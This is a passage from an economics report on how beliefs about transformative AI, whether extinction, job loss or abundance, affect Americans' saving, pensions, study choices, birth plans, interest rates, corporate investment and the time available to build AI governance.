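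Many members of the International Atomic Energy Agency have not paid their share of its budget. In June 2026 the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not yet paid that year's dues, according to a European Union statement to its board, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Carlson and Tilemann (2026) write in an opinion column, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, that the United States and China together owe 45 percent of the budget and increasingly pay late. They also blame the large Western contributors, who began to hold down the budgets of UN agencies in the 1980s, when fear of nuclear war was high. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years in arrears, so a government can leave the inspectors short of money for a long time without penalty.

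## What people who expect AI upheaval do with their money and plans

In October 2025, 53 percent of American adults told pollsters that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In most polls of the early Cold War, about as many Americans expected a world war within ten years. But expectations about AI are more varied than expectations about war were. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could kill people, put them out of work or make them rich. People who expect to die or to become rich have less reason to save for old age, while people who expect to lose their jobs have more. We therefore need to know which outcome people expect to interpret what they do.

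### What Americans expect from AI

The 53 percent comes from a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 adults, only 20 percent of whom thought it very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The question gave no date beyond "some point in the future", so the answers do not imply any particular annual risk, and they may include people who expect extinction too far in the future, such as in 2300, to have a reason to stop paying into a pension.

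Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In the same survey, 61 percent thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it would probably become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24 percent must have called both likely. Some of them may have meant only that each had a fair chance. These questions also had no "not sure" option, so people without an opinion had to give one.

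Only 32 percent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives. At least a fifth of respondents therefore thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not say it would be mostly bad for them. They may expect this to happen after they die, or they may judge their own prospects separately from the world's, as many teenagers did under the nuclear threat.

Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When YouGov asked Americans in March 2026 how concerned they were that a technology would end the human race, 41 percent were very or somewhat concerned and 45 percent were not. Fewer people expressed concern than had called destruction by AI likely, even though this question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons.

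The share of people who expect AI to reduce jobs has grown. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 71 percent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025.

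Few people share Musk's optimism. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 60 percent of respondents thought AI would probably help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, but only 10 percent expected its effect on humanity to be mostly positive. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 16 percent of respondents expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years and 23 percent expected it to be good for them personally.

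The table compares the answers by age. The first column of figures divides the age groups at 45 and 65 instead of 50 and 65.

| Age | AI is likely to destroy humanity | AI will lead to fewer jobs | AI will be bad for society | AI will be bad for me |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 45% | 73% | 48% | 37% |
| 30–49 | 58% | 74% | 39% | 30% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 72% | 38% | 28% |
| 65 and over | 47% | 63% | 35% | 28% |

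Adults under 30 were the least likely to expect AI to destroy humanity but the most pessimistic about its effects on society and on themselves. So if AI is changing young people's plans, the cause is more likely to be fear for their careers than fear of extinction.

The average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, or about 10.6 percent a year, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026). In the earlier example of a person who earns 100 now and expects 100 later, a 20 percent chance that the later income will fall by half should lead them to save about 8. Fear of AI on this scale should therefore noticeably increase precautionary saving.

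How soon people expect a threat should also affect their plans, but telling them that it is close may not worry them more. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told randomly chosen groups of Americans that AI capable of replacing jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the 2026 date were not significantly more worried than those given 2060, when someone who was 28 at the time of the experiment would be nearing retirement. If the earlier date did not worry people more, it probably would not change their pension plans either.

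### Workers who fear losing their jobs

The best evidence on saving comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (2026), by Cecelia Chapleau, Daniel Cooper and Rees Hagler. It uses an online survey of about 1,300 household heads, conducted in December 2024 and again in December 2025, and its analysis covers only those with jobs. In December 2025, about 10 percent of them feared losing their own job to AI, while 60 percent expected layoffs or falling employment in their industry.

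The survey asked people whether they agreed that they would save a smaller part of their pay in the coming year than in the current one. The share who agreed rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 21 percent in 2025. Workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to agree than those who did not, after the economists controlled for income, age, family situation and other differences. The theory of precautionary saving predicts the opposite relationship.

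The table shows how this fear combined with the year of the survey and with rising prices.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in the share who expected to save less |
|---|---|---|
| Not worried about AI, 2025 | Not worried, 2024 | 10 points |
| Worried about AI, either year | Not worried, 2024 | about 15 points |
| Not worried, but could afford less than a year before, 2025 | Not worried and could afford as much | 13 points |
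| Worried and could afford less, 2025 | Not worried and could afford as much | nearly twice as large |

The first two rows imply that worried workers were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save less in 2024, but only about 5 points more likely in 2025. By then, more of the workers who were not afraid of AI also expected to save less. Prices are one likely reason. In 2025, 41 percent of workers said they could no longer afford everything they had bought the year before, and being unable to afford it had about twice as much effect on their saving plans as fear of AI.

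Worried workers may simply have expected to have less money to save. Someone who thinks they will lose their job next spring will expect to save less next year because they will have no pay to save from. The Boston Fed economists point out that people can save for a future loss of income only if they have money to spare and the loss does not come immediately.

The statement also compares next year with this year, which can make precautionary saving look like its opposite. Suppose a worker who normally saves 5 percent of their pay fears a layoff and saves 15 percent in 2025. If they plan to return to 5 percent in 2026, they should agree with the statement, even though they did what the theory predicts. The economists controlled for whether people's saving rate had fallen between 2023 and 2024, which helps separate out people whose finances were already getting worse but does not solve this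 problem.

The survey also defined saving as income that people neither spend nor invest. A worker who moves money from a savings account into shares, perhaps to profit from AI, would count as saving less even if they were putting as much aside for old age. The economists had no bank or pension records to check whether people did what they expected to do.

The results for particular groups are even less certain, because the economists divided only 130 people, ten percent of the 1,300, by age, sex and experience of using AI at work. Compared with younger workers who were not worried, worried workers over 45 were 21 percentage points more likely to expect to save less. Among younger women in 2025, however, those who worried about AI were less likely than others to expect to save less, which would fit precautionary saving. The economists advise caution about some of these comparisons.

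The survey had no questions about extinction or any other catastrophe, so it cannot show whether such fears shorten planning horizons. The answers resemble those of Americans who, in 1990, expected nuclear war and planned to save less, but nuclear war could have killed them, whereas workers who lose their jobs still need money. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, which uses the same survey, concludes that workers expect AI to restructure many jobs rather than eliminate human labour on a large scale.

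Pension contributions are a better measure than how much people expect to save, because contributing leaves people with less money to spend. In *Threats of AI?*, Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi used contributions to voluntary pension plans to study how workers in Luxembourg respond to the risks they see from AI. Workers' views of these risks differed considerably between social and economic groups, so simply comparing worried and unworried workers would partly compare richer and poorer ones. They therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies on finding something that affects people's saving only through its effect on their fear.

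Researchers can also change people's beliefs in experiments. In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues gave randomly chosen people in the United States and Japan information about the share of jobs generative AI might replace, and people in both countries changed their expectations. Because the researchers chose the recipients at random, gloomy personalities or money troubles should not explain any later differences between the groups. A similar experiment could tell people about forecasts of extinction and then follow their pension contributions for a year.

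### Researchers who expect extinction

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Soares thinks AI is more likely than not to wipe out humanity within ten years. In a podcast interview with *The Atlantic*, he said he has a 401(k), an American workplace pension account, from a job at Google, but has paid nothing into it for a decade.

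Whether this makes sense depends on how likely Soares thinks he is to need the money. Suppose the chance of extinction is one half over the next ten years and the danger then passes. In the simple example from the start, someone with no other income in old age should save a third of their earnings, compared with half if they were certain to survive. If the same risk continues for thirty years, the chance of surviving falls to one in eight, and they should still save a ninth. Someone who already has savings needs to add less. With a one-in-eight chance of surviving and thirty years of work ahead, a person should add nothing once their savings reach about four years' pay, ignoring interest. Soares could therefore stop contributing without being certain of extinction, if he had already saved enough.

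Soares told the interviewer that he did not think extinction was inevitable and that he was doing everything he could to prevent it. Like the Adventists who trained missionaries while they waited for Christ, he is working towards something he thinks matters more than his own old age. He expects the worst, as the people in despair in the nuclear surveys did, but he believes his actions can make a difference, which they usually did not.

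*No one in my org puts money in their pension* is an essay on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the summer of 2022, a researcher in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want, told the essay's author that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The title therefore exaggerates, since a minimum pension still involves some saving. The essay also describes a doctoral student in machine learning who expected AI to kill him. He left his course and felt much better, although his opinion of the danger had not changed.

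At an event on AI governance in London in June 2023, about 70 people were asked to place sticky notes on a graph. One axis showed how long they thought it would take to develop AI as capable as a human, and the other showed the chance that it would lead to catastrophe. The largest group of notes was around a 25 percent chance in about 20 years, and the next largest was around a 75 percent chance in about 7 years. If the catastrophe comes when the AI does or not at all, people in the first group have a 75 percent chance of surviving to old age. In the same simple example, they should save 43 percent of their earnings instead of 50 percent, and people in the second group should still save 20 percent.

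Several readers who commented on the essay were still paying into their pensions. One argued that an American retirement account usually makes sense even for people who expect AI to change everything soon, because they will need the money if life goes on much as before and can withdraw it early more easily than most people think. But another reader of the same forum, with much the same information about AI, regretted every contribution to an Australian pension after seeing new AI models in early 2024.

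People who avoid pension accounts may still be saving. They may buy shares in AI companies, give money to AI safety organisations, or keep it in an ordinary account so they can spend it before the upheaval. Paying less into a pension is therefore weaker evidence of a shortened planning horizon than spending the money.

### People who expect abundance

Musk gives the opposite reason for his advice not to save for retirement. In the podcast interview quoted at the beginning, he described AI and robotics as a "supersonic tsunami" that would end scarcity, according to Fortune (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reports that in the weeks before 12 June, Musk was still arguing that money would one day be irrelevant. On that date, the sale of shares in his rocket company SpaceX made him the world's first trillionaire.

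We can't tell from Musk's own finances whether he believes this, since a trillionaire will have enough money in old age whether or not he is right. An ordinary household that followed his advice would be taking a much larger risk. It could spend a little more in the years before abundance arrived, but it would be old and poor if abundance never came or if most of the new wealth went to the owners of AI companies. In the earlier example, even someone who was 80 percent sure that savings would be worthless should save a sixth of their earnings.

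The two expectations should affect other plans differently. A couple who believed Musk would have good reason to have children, and could afford more of them. They might still send those children to university, for the pleasure of learning if not for a career. A couple who expected extinction might do neither. Either belief could lead people to contribute less to their pensions, so researchers would need to examine several kinds of decision together to tell the two beliefs apart.

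### Why these stories cannot give a rate

Journalists interviewed Soares about his pension because he had stopped paying into it, whereas a researcher who expects catastrophe but still pays in every month is not news. If only 100 of the many thousands of people who work in AI had stopped saving, reporters could interview a different one every week for almost two years.

Online polls of people who read about AI have a similar problem, because readers choose whether to answer. If 5 percent of AI researchers had stopped saving for retirement, and they were five times as likely as their colleagues to answer a poll about it, 21 percent of respondents would say they had stopped.

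AI researchers also differ from other people in ways that affect saving. Many earn high salaries, own shares in AI companies and could easily find work again if they changed their minds, so neglecting a pension is less risky for them than for a bus driver. To find out how many have changed their plans, economists would have to check the pension records of a random sample. They could also offer these researchers a choice like the one Camping's followers faced, between a little money now and much more after the date when the researchers expect the world to change.

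### Students who change course

Students have more of their lives left to plan than workers do, and a few have given up a degree because of AI. Alice Blair entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left because she thought AI might kill her before she could graduate, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. She now works with the Center for AI Safety, which tries to reduce the dangers of AI, according to Briefly's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. She gave up a degree that would have benefited her for forty years to do work that could help within a few years, which suggests a shorter planning horizon, though she still thinks that what she does now can affect what comes later.

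Nikola Jurković, a former Harvard student quoted in the same article, makes a different argument, which does not assume that anyone will die. If AI will soon automate a student's future career, each year at university leaves one less year to earn money. Suppose a student is sure that paid work will end in ten years, and a degree takes four years. Leaving aside tuition and discounting, graduates would have to earn at least 67 percent more than other workers for the degree to pay off. If the student instead had 47 years until retirement, graduates would have to earn only about 9 percent more.

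Most students who respond to AI do something less drastic. Gallup surveyed 3,801 American students in October 2025 for *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* (2026). Sixteen percent said they had already changed their major because of AI's potential effect (21 percent of men and 12 percent of women). Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) breaks down the share who had given changing majors at least a fair amount of thought.

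| Field of study | Had thought about changing because of AI |
|---|---|
| Vocational subjects | 71% |
| Technology | 70% |
| Business | 54% |
| Humanities | 54% |
| Engineering | 52% |

A student who moves from programming to nursing because AI can write code is planning for a long career, and so are students who go to university because of AI. About 14 percent of those studying for a bachelor's degree said preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling, and 12 percent cited concern about AI's effect on the job market. Some may have given both reasons. In 1984, about half of American teenagers told Gallup that the nuclear threat had some influence on their plans, but nobody knew what kind. The newer answers are more useful because they show that some students respond to AI by looking for a better career rather than giving up on one.

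Gallup recruited students for the survey from an online panel that people choose to join, so the percentages may not apply to all American students. It questioned only people who were still enrolled, so it missed anyone who had already left because of AI or had never applied. Students who changed subject may also have had several reasons, such as bad marks or a dull course, and mentioned AI because the question mentioned it.

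Other answers suggest that AI is not driving large numbers of students away. In Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026), a third of students said they had considered leaving or interrupting their studies in the past six months, but they most often blamed stress, poor mental health and cost. Gallup (2026) also found that 67 percent of students said they had chosen to study because they expected better job opportunities, and that 58 percent of adults without a degree had thought about enrolling in the past two years. Some of those adults may never enrol, so actual enrolment over the next few years will be better evidence.

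### Children

Some commentators already blame AI for falling birth rates. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI anxiety is undermining families* (2026) argues that AI makes young people's incomes too unpredictable for them to start families. This is plausible, since American women who lived with more volatile income growth in the twentieth century had fewer children. But the piece doesn't measure AI's effect, and the American birth rate was falling long before chatbots appeared.

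Surveys about having children point mainly to other causes. The United Nations Population Fund asked young adults what stood in the way, and it lists money, infertility and chronic illness among the barriers. *New study* (Beltran-Trejo, 2026) reports that more than 108,000 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories took part, and that many still valued partnership and parenthood. People who want children but cannot afford them have not stopped planning for the future.

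A smaller American poll comes closer to measuring fear of the future. In April 2026, pollsters questioned 629 adults aged 18 to 45 who did not want children, or did not want more. Philomath News reports that 44 percent gave their finances and the current state of the world as equal reasons. "The state of the world" could mean AI, but could just as well mean war, politics or the climate. The pollsters also excluded people who wanted children, so we cannot tell whether those people were less worried.

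No large survey appears to have asked people whether AI has changed their plans for children. Researchers cannot yet use birth records instead, because children conceived after the October 2025 poll were born from July 2026 onwards. If births fall, researchers will still have to find out whether couples expected extinction or were waiting to see whether they would keep their jobs.

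## Interest rates and investment when markets expect AI abundance or extinction

If many people stopped saving because they expected AI to kill them or make them rich, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract the remaining savings. Interest rates could be a better measure of what people expect from AI than opinion polls, because they respond to everyone's saving and pollsters can't interview every household.

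### Why both beliefs should raise interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an essay on the effective altruism forum. They looked at long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. Some governments sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yield on such a bond, the yearly return to a buyer who keeps it until it matures, is a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate. In the simplest models, that rate is

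r = ρ + h + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate and ρ is time preference, the rate at which people would discount the future even if they were sure to survive and expected no change in income. The hazard rate h is the yearly chance of extinction, which adds to the interest rate just as it added to the discount rate at the start. The growth rate g is how fast people expect their consumption to rise. The elasticity of substitution σ is how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. People with a low σ who expect to be rich later want to spend some of that wealth now, so they will pay more to borrow.

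Suppose that ρ is 1 percent, σ is 1 and people expect 2 percent growth. With no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If people come to fear a 3 percent chance of extinction each year, the rate rises to 6 percent, because lenders who may not live to be repaid want a higher return. Chow and colleagues also give the extreme example of an even chance of extinction next year. Someone who borrows $10 then has only a 50 percent chance of having to repay it, so borrowing looks attractive at any rate below 100 percent.

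If people instead expect AI to raise growth from 2 to 30 percent a year, the real interest rate rises from 3 to 31 percent, because they expect soon to be so much richer that they have little reason to save. Real rates in the data Chow and colleagues collected never went above 5 percent.

They then allowed for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. In their main case, growth stays at 1.8 percent until it arrives, at which point there is a 15 percent chance that everyone dies and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent. With no prospect of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 2.8 percent. The table shows how much different forecasts should add to that rate.

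| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

In this model, the interest rate depends little on how likely AI is to be fatal. With a 45 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043, the rate is 5.8 percent if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3 percent if it is certain to kill everyone. After ten years of 30 percent annual growth, people would consume about 14 times as much, and an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth as much to them. People today would therefore have almost as little reason to save for that future as for one in which they were dead.

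At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was only 1.6 percent. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of minus 2.4 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded from these low rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it.

The formula's prediction about growth has better evidence than its prediction about extinction. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used forecasts from up to 89 countries and found that one extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with real interest rates about half a point higher on average, though expected growth never explained more than about a quarter of the variation in those rates. They found almost no research on whether fear of extinction raises interest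 rates, and relied mainly on studies of people who expected to die early. In one experiment in Malawi, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. That fits the evidence from AIDS treatment in the same country, but it doesn't show how much interest rates would move.

Growth also raises interest rates only if it makes extra money less valuable to people. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues discuss a case that supports this objection. If AI led to new goods that people strongly wanted, such as a drug that added decades to life, people would have good reason to save for those goods even if they expected to be rich. Expecting extinction would still raise interest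 rates in that case, but expecting abundance might not.

Uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate because people save more as a precaution. In a version of the formula that includes this uncertainty, the rate falls by V / (2σ²), where V is the variance of growth. If σ is 1 and people expect 5 percent growth with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, V is 0.04 and the rate falls from 6 to 4 percent.

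### Equal interest rates, opposite investment

Even if real interest rates rose, they would not show whether people expected abundance or extinction. Investment in machines and buildings might, because extinction would end their earnings while abundance could increase them. Suppose a machine costs 90 and earns 5 a year, after inflation, for thirty years. The table uses the same values of ρ and σ as before.

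| What people expect | Real interest rate | Value of the machine | Worth building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth and no risk of extinction | 3% | 98 | Yes |
| 2% growth and a 3% yearly hazard of extinction | 6% | 69 | No |
| 5% growth, with the machine's earnings rising 3% a year | 6% | 99 | Yes |
| 5% growth, with the machine's earnings unchanged | 6% | 69 | No |

The last three rows have the same interest rate, but a company should build the machine in only one of them. Expecting abundance therefore encourages investment in things that AI makes more valuable, such as power stations for data centres, but not in office blocks that AI might empty. Expecting extinction discourages both kinds of investment.

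The result for abundance also depends on σ. If σ is one half, 5 percent growth implies an interest rate of 11 percent, and even the machine with rising earnings is worth only 58, compared with 77 when people expect 2 percent growth. Economists usually set σ between 0.2 and 2, so the prospect of abundance could raise or lower the value of a typical company. Chow and colleagues therefore consider share prices a poor guide to what investors expect from AI.

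The price of AI shares relative to other shares may be more informative. In the main example in *Hedging the Singularity*, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but leaves the ordinary investor with a quarter less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent, so their stock partially insures investors against losing out to AI. A 1 percent yearly chance of such an event roughly doubles the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares relative to that of other shares. A higher risk of extinction shrinks this premium, because the insurance is worthless to investors who don't survive. Higher share prices make it cheaper for AI companies to raise money for new data centres.

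AI agents wrote that paper from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. Chen warns that another of its results is wrong as stated. The argument about extinction is simple enough to check by hand, but the size of the premium depends on his assumptions about how much investors would lose.

### Saving to own a share of AI

People who expect abundance may also save more now if they think their share of it will depend on their wealth. Maresca (2025) models this in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the model, transformative AI takes over all human work when it arrives, and the income that workers used to earn goes to whoever owns the AI. Richer households get a larger share of this AI labour, and the parameter λ sets how much larger. A household with twice as much capital as another when AI arrives gets 2^λ times as much AI labour,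 which is the same amount if λ is 0, twice as much if λ is 1 and sixteen times as much if λ is 4.

Maresca assumes 30 percent productivity growth after AI arrives and no risk of extinction. The table shows predicted real interest rates in the first year in which people hold these expectations. The predictions use two sets of forecasts for when AI will arrive, one from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users thought AI was more likely to arrive soon than Cotra did.

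| How far wealth decides ownership | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Much more than in proportion (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

In this model, interest rates and investment are both high. Capital gives a household ordinary earnings and a claim on future AI labour, while lending brings only interest, so a lender would demand a high rate to make up for the lost claim. Each additional unit of capital earns less, but households keep investing to get a larger share of AI labour. Because all households are alike and all save more, none ends up with a larger share, and they would be better off if they could agree to save less.

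When wealth does not affect ownership, households instead consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years and let the capital stock shrink, because they expect to be much richer later. Expecting abundance can therefore reduce investment before the abundance arrives, even if the abundance would then raise the return on capital.

The predicted saving rates are far too high to be realistic. With λ at 1, people initially save about 80 percent of economic output, which Maresca calls extreme. The model also assumes that everyone holds the same informed views about AI and can save as much as they like. In the Boston Fed survey, by contrast, workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were more likely than others to expect to save less.

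### Fear of extinction and spending on prevention

Growiec and Prettner argue that fear of extinction makes people less willing to pay for prevention. If so, the result could be a vicious circle, since less prevention would make extinction more likely and people even more impatient. They infer this from discount rates and do not model how much people would spend on prevention. A larger risk shortens the future that prevention would protect, but it can also leave more risk to remove. To see which effect is stronger, suppose people have an ordinary discount rate of 3 percent and steady consumption. With a 1 percent yearly hazard, their future is worth 25 years of consumption today (1/(0.03 + 0.01)). The next table shows how many years' worth they would gain from each of two permanent reductions in the hazard.

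| Yearly hazard | Gain from cutting the hazard by a tenth | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 years | 0.6 years |
| 3% | 0.9 years | 0.3 years |
| 10% | 0.6 years | 0.06 years |

Growiec and Prettner argue that as the hazard grows, people have less reason to pay for a measure that removes a fixed amount of risk. If the measure instead removes a fixed proportion of the risk, their reason to pay grows until the hazard is about as high as their ordinary discount rate, then weakens. Better testing of AI systems might catch the same proportion of dangerous ones however many there are, in which case people would have more reason to pay for it as their fear grew from a low level.

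Fear of extinction could also lead far-sighted people to invest less in AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a benevolent planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI if the risk of extinction cannot be reduced to zero. Companies that stopped building data centres for that reason would give up profits to protect the future, so a fall in AI investment would not necessarily mean that people had become impatient.

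### Bond yields and AI spending since 2022

By early 2026, the yield on 30-year inflation-linked US bonds had risen to around 2.5 percent, from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. In the model by Chow and colleagues, yields could rise this much if people who had previously given AI no thought came to put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at a little under 20 percent. If that explained the rise, yields should have risen when AI companies announced better models, but they fell.

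Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was due to chance, they compared the release dates with 5,000 random sets of dates. The fall was statistically significant in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but with 30 days on either side it was not significant after they corrected for the number of bonds tested.

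They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus brought forward or pushed back their expected date for general artificial intelligence. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected it sooner, but not around the other 13. This makes coincidence less likely. However, 16 of the releases came in 2025, so many of the windows overlap and they are far from independent tests.

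Taken literally, the simplest model would imply that each release made investors think a transformed world was less likely. They would have lowered either their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the yearly chance. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these numbers may seem surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

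In a later model by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may make people who own risky assets richer and people who rely on wages and safe bonds poorer. The second group then wants to save more, which lowers the return on bonds. Chow and colleagues had argued that inequality would matter less, because rich investors who expected to become even richer would have the most influence on interest rates. The two sides disagree largely about which households' saving decisions set the price of safe bonds.

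AI could also lower yields by enriching people who save much of their income, or by increasing tax revenue and making government debt safer. The cost of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against the safer-debt explanation. Andrews and Farboodi could not determine which explanation was right. But the fall in yields counts against the idea that news of AI progress made investors as a whole less willing to lend for the long term.

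Spending on data centres has grown enormously. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest more than $600 billion that year, much of it in AI. These plans fit an expectation of high returns much better than one of imminent extinction, but they are weaker evidence of a long planning horizon. Companies may replace AI chips after about five years. A 3 percent yearly risk of extinction reduces the value of a machine that earns a steady return for five years by only about 8 percent, compared with 30 percent for one that earns for thirty years. A company that expected the world to end within a few decades could therefore still buy chips, though it would have more reason to hesitate over a nuclear power station.

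In February 2026, Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in British pounds that pays about 6 percent interest. The sale is better evidence of the buyers' expectations than of Alphabet's, because a company that expected extinction would gladly sell a bond it would probably never have to repay. But even the buyers do not need to believe that Alphabet or anyone else will exist in 2126, since at 6 percent, the payments due after the first thirty years make up only about a sixth of the bond's price. Still, a buyer who came to believe there was a 1 percent chance of extinction each year should pay about 14 percent less for the bond.

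### Why markets may miss these beliefs

The people who are sure that AI will transform or end the world may be too few to raise interest rates. If 2 percent of households with average savings stopped saving, a national saving rate of 5 percent would fall only to 4.9 percent. Beliefs reported in polls might not affect rates much either, because many of the Americans who say AI is likely to destroy humanity may expect this too far in the future to change how much they save.

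Chow and colleagues reply that a few investors with a lot of money could correct the market. Anyone who thinks real rates are too low can borrow government bonds, sell them, and buy them back for less if rates rise. A rise of three percentage points would reduce the price of a typical fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by about 60 percent. They estimate that at least $1 trillion was at stake in the US government bond market alone, and they name one AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, who had written publicly about making such a bet.

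But the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. If AI kills everyone without much warning, the investor gains nothing, and if it makes everyone rich, the winnings hardly matter. Even an investor who was certain about AI would therefore have limited reason to bet. Chow and colleagues accept that extinction could make the bet worthless, but think this requires both a very sudden catastrophe and investors who do not see it coming. They also point out that people who expect extinction can borrow and spend the money now, whether or not anyone else changes their mind. Most people cannot borrow large sums for decades without collateral, so this would probably have little effect on interest rates.

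Many other things move interest rates. In 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States rose two percentage points, from minus 0.4 to 1.6 percent, nearly twice the effect the model predicts for a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. Chow and colleagues attributed the rise to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Longer retirements and slower population growth also affect real rates, but over decades. A gradual increase in the number of people who expect AI to transform the world could easily go unnoticed among these changes.

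## What shorter horizons would do to AI governance

Investors can change their plans in an afternoon, but governments need far longer to build governance capacity, meaning the staff, standing bodies, laws, budgets, data and agreements that let a society direct a technology. If ministers, officials and voters expect AI to radically change society soon, they may never start work that takes ten years to produce results.

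### How long governance takes to build

A government can get a promise from a company or issue an emergency order within months, but setting up a testing body or passing a statute takes years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. It takes a decade or more to train senior officials, agree technical standards, give judges experience of AI cases, or negotiate a treaty and make it work. Countries first signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years after Ireland proposed it.

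Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance each year that AI will overturn everything. By their estimate, a project that takes t years has a 0.9^t chance of being ready before that happens. The building times in the table are rough.

| Part of governance capacity | Time to build | Chance of being ready first |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment or emergency order | 6 months | 95% |
| Testing body | 2 years | 81% |
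| Statute with a working regulator | 5 years | 59% |
| Technical standards, trained senior officials | 10 years | 35% |
| Courts with long experience of AI, treaty with working inspections | 15 years | 21% |

Officials who think the upheaval will make a project useless should count only the years it operates before then. For the same cost, a five-year project has to do 1.7 times as much good per year as a measure that works immediately, and a 15-year project almost five times as much. An official could therefore reason correctly and still prefer a weak pledge to a strong treaty. But if the chance of upheaval were 3 percent a year, the 15-year project would have a 63 percent chance of being ready before the upheaval, so the case against slow work depends on the annual chance being high.

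Forecasters disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. In the essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, and thinks it is as likely to come after 2038 as before. On that view, a five-year project has about an 80 percent chance of being ready before transformative AI arrives, and a twelve-year project has about a 50 percent chance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects it sooner. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28 percent chance during the current American presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later still. Even on this forecast, a project that takes until January 2033 has a 37 percent chance of being ready first.

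A forecast of advanced AI in 10 to 20 years was considered early before ChatGPT but is now considered late. Even if the longest forecasts are right, then, governments would have barely enough time to build the institutions that are slowest to build, and only if they start soon.

### When slow work is still worth starting

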